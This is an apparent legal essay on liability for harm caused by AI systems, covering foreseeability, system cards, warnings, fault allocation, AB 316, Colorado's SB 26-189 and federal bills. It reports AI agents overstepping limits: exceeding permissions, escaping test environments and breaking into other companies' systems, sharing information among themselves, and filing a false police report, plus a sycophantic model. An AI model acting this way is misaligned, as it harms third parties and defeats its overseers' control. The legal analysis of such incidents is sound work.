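If courts treated every surprise as foreseeable, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Negligence would still differ from strict liability, because the claimant would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. But a court looking back on a terrible accident may be too quick to find one.

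Rane proposes that courts presume AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing a full analysis of its model's behavior, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses. Such testing is realistic for a tool that screens job applicants, but much harder for a general model with thousands of uses, where the deployer may be the only party able to assemble a representative sample.

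### A developer's own tests as evidence

Many developers release a new model with a "system card", a report on how they tested the model and what went wrong. Like Google's internal reports in *Garcia*, system cards can help claimants prove what the developer knew. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI.

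In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in California, asking for a court order but no damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and Anthropic's recent statement that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

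Musk's remark provides almost no evidence about the risks of any particular product. Anthropic's warnings to investors are more specific. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's filing listed the risk that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". But companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, so such a warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected a particular agent to do a particular thing. It would mainly make it hard for the company to argue later that nobody could have imagined a rogue agent.

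A test result for the product that caused the harm is much stronger evidence, especially if the developer had it before release. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports claims that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If the claimants prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it knew nothing about the people who were hurt. VandeHei and Allen note that punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant, can depend on whether the company knew of a danger and released the product anyway.

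Bloch (2026), in *AI models broke out of a testing environment*, points to a growing number of earlier examples of AI going rogue during tests. A developer that never ran such a test could still be responsible for what it would have learned by reading other companies' published results.

It is less clear how much of this a deployer has to read. A bank that lets an agent move customers' money should probably study the system card, or pay someone who can. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of a café owner who uses a chatbot to write menus.

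Developers can also use the same documents in their defence. VandeHei and Allen expect the companies' lawyers to argue that the companies spoke often about dangers and worked to protect users. This argument is persuasive if the developer acted on what it found. It is weaker if the developer reported a problem and then released the system without addressing it.

### Does a warning pass the risk to the deployer?

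Suppose a developer warns customers that its agent exceeded its permissions in 3% of tests when it could not complete a task any other way. A wholesaler reads the warning but gives the agent the login for its main bank account. The agent can't find enough money to pay a supplier, so it uses money the wholesaler was holding for a customer.

The warning makes it much easier to show that the wholesaler was careless, because the wholesaler knew about the danger and controlled the login. But the warning doesn't necessarily protect the developer. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a maker generally can't rely on a warning if it could reasonably have designed the danger out of the product. The developer may still be liable if it could have cheaply blocked payments from accounts that the user hadn't approved, since it could foresee that some customers would ignore the warning.

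Rane cites litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and prevented the crash. Rane writes that the jury found this argument unconvincing, which slightly overstates the verdict. The jury put most of the fault on the driver but held Tesla partly responsible.

A warning also has to be specific enough to act on. The wholesaler wouldn't know from "AI can make mistakes" to keep the agent away from its main account, but it would from the 3% figure. The customer whose money disappeared never saw either warning, so it is hard to argue that they accepted the risk.

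Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents* argues that vendors should not be able to market agents as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for unauthorized actions. Developers are unsure how well their disclaimers will work. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions uncertainty about both its liability and its contract protections.

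### Does liability for knowledge punish testing?

A developer may be tempted to test less or write less down to avoid creating such evidence. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to push hard for less candor and call this "the rational legal move". Rane sees a paradox, because the companies best able to foresee harmful behavior currently have the least incentive to look for it.

The incentive depends on what the developer can do about a problem once it finds one. Suppose a model has a flaw that would cause $10 million in harm:

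| Developer's choice | Harm | Chance that claimants prove negligence | Expected cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $10 million | 30% | $3 million |
| Tests, finds the flaw and changes nothing | $10 million | 90% | $9 million |
| Tests and spends $1 million on testing and a fix | $2 million | 30% | $1.6 million |

With these invented figures, testing saves the developer money if the developer can fix the flaw. If it can't, and plans to release the model anyway, testing triples its expected liability. So the objection is strongest for problems that nobody knows how to remove, such as a hidden tendency that appears only after fine-tuning. Even then, the developer could restrict the model's use or delay its release, but either would reduce its sales.

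One reply is that skipping a test can itself be careless, which would raise the 30% in the first row and make ignorance less attractive. This argument works well for tests that the whole industry uses. For an unusual test, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have run it and what it would have found, and the model may have changed by the time of the claim.

Willful blindness also limits this defence. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cites *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was probably true and taken steps to avoid confirming it. An email from a manager canceling a safety test because "we don't want this in writing" could meet that standard, but simply never thinking of the test would not.

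Governments could also require developers to test systems before release and disclose the results, as Rane proposes, so that a company could not gain an advantage by staying quiet. The rule's effectiveness would depend on which tests it required, and developers might still avoid testing for anything else.

Another option is to keep some safety reports out of court. US law protects certain reports that hospitals prepare to learn from medical errors, but patients can still use their ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's internal analysis but not the logs of what its model did. This would encourage developers to be candid, but claimants would lose some of their best evidence, and companies might label every embarrassing document a safety report.

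### Refusing to blame the system

Some defendants have gone further than arguing that they couldn't foresee the harm and tried to separate themselves from what their systems said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that it was possible to claim a reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

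The tribunal summarised Air Canada's position as being that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this remarkable. Schneier recounts it as the airline's reason for denying responsibility. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded about C$650 in damages.

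The case is a useful example of a deployer trying and failing to blame its software. But it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions do not bind other courts. The firm that supplied the chatbot was not a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from it.

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that Google's AI search summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections available to search engines and hosting services (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

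PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they included claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left the victims without a legal remedy. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but that is a poor answer when a claim appeared in none of the sources.

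The court ordered Google to stop repeating the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under German law, a claimant can get such an order without proving fault, so it did not matter whether Google could have foreseen these falsehoods. A claim for damages would usually require fault, so foreseeability could matter there.

The order is also only preliminary, and Tech Times reported in June that Google planned to appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The German law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with a second decision that took a different approach, although both courts accepted that a provider can be liable for an AI output that readers would understand as the provider's own statement.

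California has dealt with the same argument by statute. Under AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to both developers and deployers.

But AB 316 does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that others were at fault, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

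Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent cancels a patient's operation. The clinic can argue in its defence that it had given the agent access only to routine appointments, that the developer had confirmed this limit, and that no reasonable clinic would have expected the agent to get around it. This argument concerns what the clinic did and knew, so the patient can test it against the evidence. The clinic can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to cancel the operation.

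The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and it may change less than its supporters hope. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A court could have applied that rule to an AI system without AB 316. The new law mainly saves claimants from arguing over whether a machine can be responsible, and leaves the dispute over foreseeability unchanged.

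### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Strict liability should make foreseeability less important, but it still matters to some extent in both European and US law. Under the "development-risk defense" in the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge.

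The defence does not depend on what the manufacturer itself knew. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the same defence in the 1985 directive, the EU Court of Justice held that the standard includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just what an industry normally uses. A developer offering fine-tuning in 2027 could hardly argue that emergent misalignment was undiscoverable, because researchers had described it publicly two years earlier.

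Under the new directive, the relevant knowledge also includes anything discovered while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January with a defect that no known test can find. In March, a university publishes a test that finds it. If the developer still hosts the chatbot and it injures someone in June, the developer can no longer rely on the fact that the defect was undetectable in January.

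The case is harder when a developer knows its models sometimes misbehave but can't tell when they will. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered claims over blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first had no way to tell which bags. The judge refused to apply the defense because the risk itself was known. Claimants could make a similar argument about AI, though "this blood may carry hepatitis C" is a much more precise warning than "this model may do something unexpected".

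The defence is not available everywhere. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive, and the new directive allows countries to keep such rules.

In the United States, defendants make a related "state-of-the-art" argument. They can argue that no safer design was feasible when they sold the product or, in a case about warnings, that nobody could have known of the danger. California's Supreme Court accepted the argument about warnings in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), which let asbestos makers show that a risk was neither known nor knowable from the scientific knowledge available at the time.

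Both arguments fit emergent misbehavior better than they fit familiar problems such as flattery or invented facts. A developer could plausibly say that no one knew how to prevent a new kind of failure. But it would then have to explain why it released the model for a use in which such a failure could seriously hurt someone.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had left the environment where it was testing their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during similar tests.

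The companies explained these incidents differently. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left test environments connected to the internet. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company and that Irregular, an outside firm testing the model, had accidentally given it internet access. OpenAI's agents had also used the systems of another company, Modal, before reaching Hugging Face. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that Modal's chief technology officer traced the exposure to a customer's settings and said Modal's own platform had not been breached.

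Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, blame OpenAI's management. They argue that investigators who call the agents "rogue" risk building the company's defense for it, because the word suggests that nobody could have controlled them. Their timeline is damaging to any claim of surprise:

- **May 26:** An OpenAI team noticed that an agent had accessed the internet without permission, but did not shut it down.
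- **June 27:** A monitoring alert led staff to discover that agents were sharing information with one another. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **July 5:** Another alert revealed that agents had seriously compromised an internal system. OpenAI took some precautions and resumed the work on July 7.
- **July 10 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI could argue that none of the earlier events involved an attack on another company. This has some force if a court asks whether OpenAI could foresee a break-in at Hugging Face. But the alerts are very strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee the broader danger that its agents would go beyond the limits of the test. It seems fairer to ask about that danger, because OpenAI's staff had seen it and could have stopped the test in response.

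Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. But on September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order against further unauthorized access. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

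Criminal liability would be harder to establish. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires that a person accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally, and no court has decided how to apply this to an autonomous agent. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the Act's provision on recklessness, but it covers reckless damage that follows intentional access, so a prosecutor would still have to show that someone intended the agents to enter a system without permission. They also cite a 1991 ruling that upheld a conviction over a self-spreading program, but the program's creator had deliberately released it to enter other people's computers.

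Alston & Bird distinguishes deployers by what they asked an agent to do. Someone who tells an agent to hack a rival is responsible just as if they had used any other tool. If the instructions were vague, responsibility may depend on whether unauthorized access was a foreseeable way for a capable agent to follow them. If the agent did something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, criminal intent is hard to prove. That defense is weaker if the operator ignored earlier warnings, disabled safeguards or knowingly gave the agent too much access.

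This defence weakens as incidents accumulate. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs list several later incidents, including a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. A company that gave an agent broad access in June 2026 might have been surprised when the agent broke into another firm's systems. By December, a similar company would find it much harder to explain why it hadn't considered that possibility. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

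Most of these incidents happened during tests that the developers ran themselves, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an ordinary customer. Meta's case is closer to that situation, because Meta trained the model and another firm was running the test. Even so, lawyers are already advising deployers to prepare. Alston & Bird recommends that they keep a list of all the agents they use, limit what each one can access, save logs of instructions and approvals, and rehearse their response to an agent that exceeds its authority. Hunton tells customers to ask how quickly they can shut an agent down and whether the vendor can change its abilities after the sale.

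Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it and what they relied on to contain the risk. Such a record can help defend against a claim of recklessness. But it also proves that the company knew about the risk, so it is much less helpful if the company wrote down a sensible precaution and never took it.

The same applies to warnings from the vendor. Saul Ewing's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident* suggests contracts that require vendors to report containment failures quickly, for example within 24 to 48 hours. A deployer that receives such a report on Monday can switch the agent off before it causes harm. If the deployer leaves the agent running and it causes harm on Thursday, the deployer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

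## How is the bill split when both are at fault?

If a developer sells an agent with a dangerous flaw and a deployer keeps using it after a warning, a court may find both at fault. The court then has to decide how much each one pays and who bears the loss if one can't pay. Both decisions depend on the state and the type of claim, and a contract between the two companies can then shift the cost from one to the other.

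### A $10 million loss

Suppose a small trucking company uses an AI agent to schedule its drivers. The developer knew from tests that the agent sometimes ignored rest limits when deliveries ran late, but sold it anyway. The trucking company was supposed to have a person approve every schedule, but had stopped doing so. The agent schedules a driver for 20 hours, he falls asleep, and his truck hits a cyclist. Her losses come to $10 million. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the trucking company.

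Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. The cyclist collects $6 million from the developer and $4 million from the trucking company.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $10 million from either company, but no more than that in total. If she collects it all from the developer, the developer can then claim $4 million from the trucking company, which is called a claim for contribution. As long as both companies can pay, each ends up paying what it would under several liability, but the developer, not the cyclist, has to pursue the trucking company.

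An indemnity can shift more of the loss than contribution can. If the trucking company had promised to cover any claim arising from its use of the agent, the developer could try to recover its own $6 million too. If it succeeded, the trucking company would bear the whole loss, even though the jury found it less to blame.

Contribution isn't always available. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company liable for price-fixing cannot make the other participants share the damages. Under federal law, a landlord that lost at trial over its use of pricing software therefore couldn't seek contribution from the vendor. The same year, in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union*, the court refused to let an employer seek contribution from unions under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

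### When the deployer has no money

Now suppose the trucking company is bankrupt and pays nothing. The developer's right to contribution is worthless, so the choice of rule decides who bears the missing $4 million. The table also shows what happens if the developer is the one that goes bankrupt:

| Rule | Trucking company (40%) can't pay | Developer (60%) can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Developer pays $6 million; cyclist loses $4 million | Trucking company pays $4 million; cyclist loses $6 million |
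| Joint and several liability | Developer pays $10 million | Trucking company pays $10 million |
| Joint liability only above 50% of the fault | Developer pays $10 million | Trucking company pays $4 million; cyclist loses $6 million |

The rule in the last row is a compromise. In states that use it, the threshold is most often 50% or 51%, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how people divide fault for harm involving AI.

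Other courts and legislatures divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Suppose the jury had put 10% of the fault on the cyclist for riding without lights, 50% on the developer and 40% on the bankrupt trucking company. The developer and the cyclist would split the trucking company's $4 million five to one, so the developer would pay about $8.3 million in total and the cyclist would bear about $1.7 million. A California appeals court used this method in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), where shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

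Joint liability is easy to defend when the cyclist did nothing wrong, because someone has to bear the share of the damages that the insolvent deployer can't pay, and the developer helped cause the accident. It is harder to defend when the developer's share of the fault is tiny. A developer with 1% of the fault could have to pay for a deployer's much worse conduct, which it had no power to stop.

### One jury's split: Tesla and a distracted driver

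In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between the maker of an automated system and the person using it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

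In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla was liable for only its own share of that compensation, about $42.6 million. McGee had settled with the claimants and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury could still assign him a share. Under joint and several liability, the claimants could also have sought McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla, less any credit for his settlement.

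The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Although the jury had found Tesla only one-third at fault, the company owed about $243 million in total, far more than the entire compensation award.

The jury found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn about its dangers. It didn't publish its reasons, but the claimants had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and oversold what the system could do. McGee testified that he had trusted Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. Tesla blamed him entirely, pointing out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

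In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The case shows that a user's obvious carelessness does not necessarily free the maker from liability, especially if the maker could have expected that carelessness. It is weaker evidence about emergent misbehavior, because Tesla knew Autopilot had trouble on such roads. McGee was also a private driver, and a jury might expect more of a trucking company that had agreed to check an agent's work.

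### A vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring decisions at all. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

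Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer and that its customers made the decisions. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to sort applicants but which plays no part in choosing them.

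Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let Mobley argue that its tools had a "disparate impact", meaning they disadvantaged a protected group without enough justification. This theory suits emergent misbehavior quite well because Mobley doesn't need to prove that anyone told the software to reject older people.

The theory also lets applicants sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over who had used the platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its customers' systems rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. In early 2026, the two sides were still disputing which claims could go forward, and the court had not decided whether the tools discriminate, which Workday denies.

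Treating Workday as an agent doesn't excuse the employers, since a company can't avoid discrimination law by handing its hiring to someone else. But if an applicant wins a Title VII suit against an employer, the *Northwest Airlines* decision would probably prevent the employer from demanding contribution from Workday, so the employer would have to rely on its contract. The agent theory is also unlikely to make a company liable for supplying a general model to the vendor, unless the employers had delegated decisions to that company as well.

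### Colorado divides fault by statute

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will have an explicit rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. The fault rule applies only to claims under the state's discrimination laws, so it would cover a rejected tenant who alleges racial bias, but not a tenant whose landlord overcharges everyone, or the injured cyclist.

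In these claims, "fault shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault". If a job applicant wins $500,000 and the court puts 70% of the fault on the developer, the developer's share is $350,000.

The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". A job applicant could therefore still argue, if the employer has gone bankrupt, that existing discrimination law makes the developer liable for the full amount. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the law as ruling out joint and several liability, which is broader than what the text says.

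Under this section, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way that was "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for by the developer". If a company sells software for arranging interview times and an employer uses it to decide whom to hire, only the employer can be liable.

The law also stops the two companies from undoing this division by contract. If an indemnity covers a company's liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision, the clause is "contrary to public policy and void". This rule doesn't apply to a developer that gave the deployer the required documentation if the deployer then used the product in an unintended way. Both companies can still buy insurance.

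The law doesn't give people a new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce its rules on documentation and notices. An applicant has to bring a claim under an existing discrimination law, and the new rule then determines how the court divides the fault.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law that this one replaces, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Goodwin points out that the replacement has no explicit duty of care, so a similar challenge would have fewer grounds.

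### Misbehavior during an intended use

Suppose a hospital in Denver uses a tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs, exactly as the developer advertises. After an update, the tool starts marking down people with gaps of more than a year in their work history, though nobody instructed it to. Many of the applicants who lose out are women who took time off to raise children.

Colorado's test concerns how the hospital used the tool, and the hospital used it to rank applicants. The developer therefore can't call this an unintended use just because it didn't intend the result, and it remains open to liability for emergent misbehavior during ordinary use.

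The developer may have a better argument if its contract allows the tool's use only when a trained person reviews every ranking. If the hospital skipped some reviews, the developer could say that the use was no longer intended. Goodwin expects the law to encourage developers to define intended uses clearly in their contracts. But the statute joins its list of uses with "or", which suggests that marketing the tool for a use is enough to make that use intended. A developer that advertises instant automatic rankings would struggle to rely on a stricter clause in its contract.

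Even when the use was clearly intended, the court has to divide the fault, which the statute does not define. The hospital could have compared how often the tool recommended men and women, and the developer could have tested the update on old applications. If both had taken reasonable care, a court looking only for carelessness would have no fault to divide, even though the women might still have a valid disparate-impact claim. Considering control as well would probably be fairer, and would put more of the responsibility on the developer that made the update.

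The notice rules may also leave the hospital uninformed. A developer must tell deployers about an update that it knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to affect results significantly. If it reasonably thought the update was minor, it would have had no duty to warn the hospital. That would help the developer show it complied with the law, but also help the hospital explain why it didn't check.

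Fine-tuning also makes the split difficult. The original company stops counting as the developer if an unrelated company changes what the system is for. If the hospital fine-tunes the tool on its own past hiring decisions, the tool's purpose is still to rank nurses, so the original company remains the developer. The court would then have to account for the hospital's biased data when weighing the relative fault of the two.

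The law often won't cover the company that trained the underlying general model. A chatbot isn't covered if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. The maker of a component also doesn't count as a developer if another company builds the component into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. A model developer might therefore avoid this law by having such a usage policy and little contact with its customers, even if its model was the source of the bias.

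### Two plans in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* explains. The Justice Department and state attorneys general could also sue, according to Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*.

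The proposed legislation focuses on developers, who could be liable for defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system went into use. A deployer would take on a developer's liability mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The legislation would also limit developers' ability to escape liability by contract. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, states could keep or pass stronger protections.

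Under these rules, the cyclist would have a federal claim against the developer for selling an agent that ignored rest limits. She would probably have to sue the trucking company for negligence under state law, because the company neither modified the agent nor deliberately misused it.

Reason (2025) suggested that *Garcia* and *Raine* could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. That was a fair argument for letting the courts rule first, but *Garcia* has since settled, and *Raine* was still in its early stages in 2026.

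Hawley's newer proposal gives deployers a larger share of responsibility. In September 2026, after developers disclosed that their agents had hacked other organizations, he announced a bill that would make AI firms liable if they designed an agent recklessly and users liable if they deployed one recklessly (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then introduced the bill (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It would impose both civil and criminal liability for hacking.

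Accounts of the bill differ on the standard for developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news article, calls the bill the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The developer standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness.

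If this account is right, the bill would put most of the responsibility for emergent hacking on developers. Suppose an accounting firm tells its agent to collect overdue invoices, and the agent breaks into a customer's email to find out why it hasn't paid. The accounting firm would have a good defense, because it did not know the agent would do this. The developer would have trouble denying that a capable coding agent can hack, so its defense would depend on its safeguards.

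At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also argued that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already support civil claims. He thought criminal law would be harder to apply in some cases because it often requires proof of intent.

If a court applied separate tests to the developer and the accounting firm and found both liable, it would still need a rule, such as several or joint liability, to decide how much each one pays.

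Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, Roll Call reports. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing their own legislation on company liability. Representative Lori Trahan has already proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

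### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Most of these rules depend on someone dividing fault into percentages, and in US trials that is often a jury. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 Americans, recruited online, would do it. Each participant judged two of four stories:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a cloned voice helps to convince a man that someone has kidnapped his wife.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man follows an AI-written diet that a friend gave him, despite his history of kidney problems.
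- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor gives an author's unpublished book to an AI system, which later reveals it.
- **Data loss:** an AI agent deletes business files from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

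Among participants who passed the attention checks, 36% had blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they had to move that blame, the AI company often did not receive all of it. Three participants started with the same division of fault in the manuscript story and ended up with very different ones:

| | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
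| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the author had lost $10 million, several liability would make the AI company pay $5.5 million under A's answer and $3 million under C's.

Participants blamed the AI system in 97 of the answers the researchers analyzed. In 71 of these (73%), the victim's or user's share later rose noticeably. But many of these participants, like B, simply scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the figure fell to 27%, which is better evidence that people were shifting blame away from the company.

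Even the 27% needs some caution, because every participant was told to remove the AI system. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still included, so it is hard to know how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another.

If a court treated the AI system like an employee, the company would be liable for the system's whole share of the fault. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

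In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned about a rule with a sharp threshold and saw how their percentages would change each party's payment. Only 10 of their 258 answers then moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only about rules without thresholds. One participant raised the AI company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything, and justified this with an assumption about the company's promises that was not in the story.

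Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply when careless companies and users cause a single harm with generative AI. They think juries would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich company pay. The experiment gives this some support, but it involved no real victim who might go uncompensated. Their proposal also wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

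Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and the deployer as one company, reasoning that two corporations can settle their shares by contract. That makes sense for a bank and a large AI developer with teams of lawyers, but it is much less convincing for a small trucking company that accepted standard terms without negotiating.

### What the standard contract does

Standard terms for business AI services generally favor the vendor. They disclaim most promises about the accuracy of outputs and often cap the vendor's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many also require customers to indemnify the vendor for at least some claims over how they use the service.

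Vendors do accept one substantial risk, which is copyright claims over AI outputs. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all offered to protect business customers against these claims, subject to conditions. This protection may apply if a customer's marketing agent copies a photograph, but it won't apply if a scheduling agent breaks rest limits.

Suppose the trucking company pays $60,000 a year for its scheduling agent, under a contract with a 12-month cap and a broad indemnity. The injured cyclist never agreed to the contract, so she can still collect her full $10 million from the companies. What happens next depends on the rule:

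- **Several liability:** She collects $6 million from the developer and $4 million from the trucking company. The developer then demands its $6 million back under the indemnity.
- **Joint and several liability:** She collects all $10 million from the trucking company, which seeks $6 million in contribution. The developer argues that it owes no more than $60,000 because of the cap.

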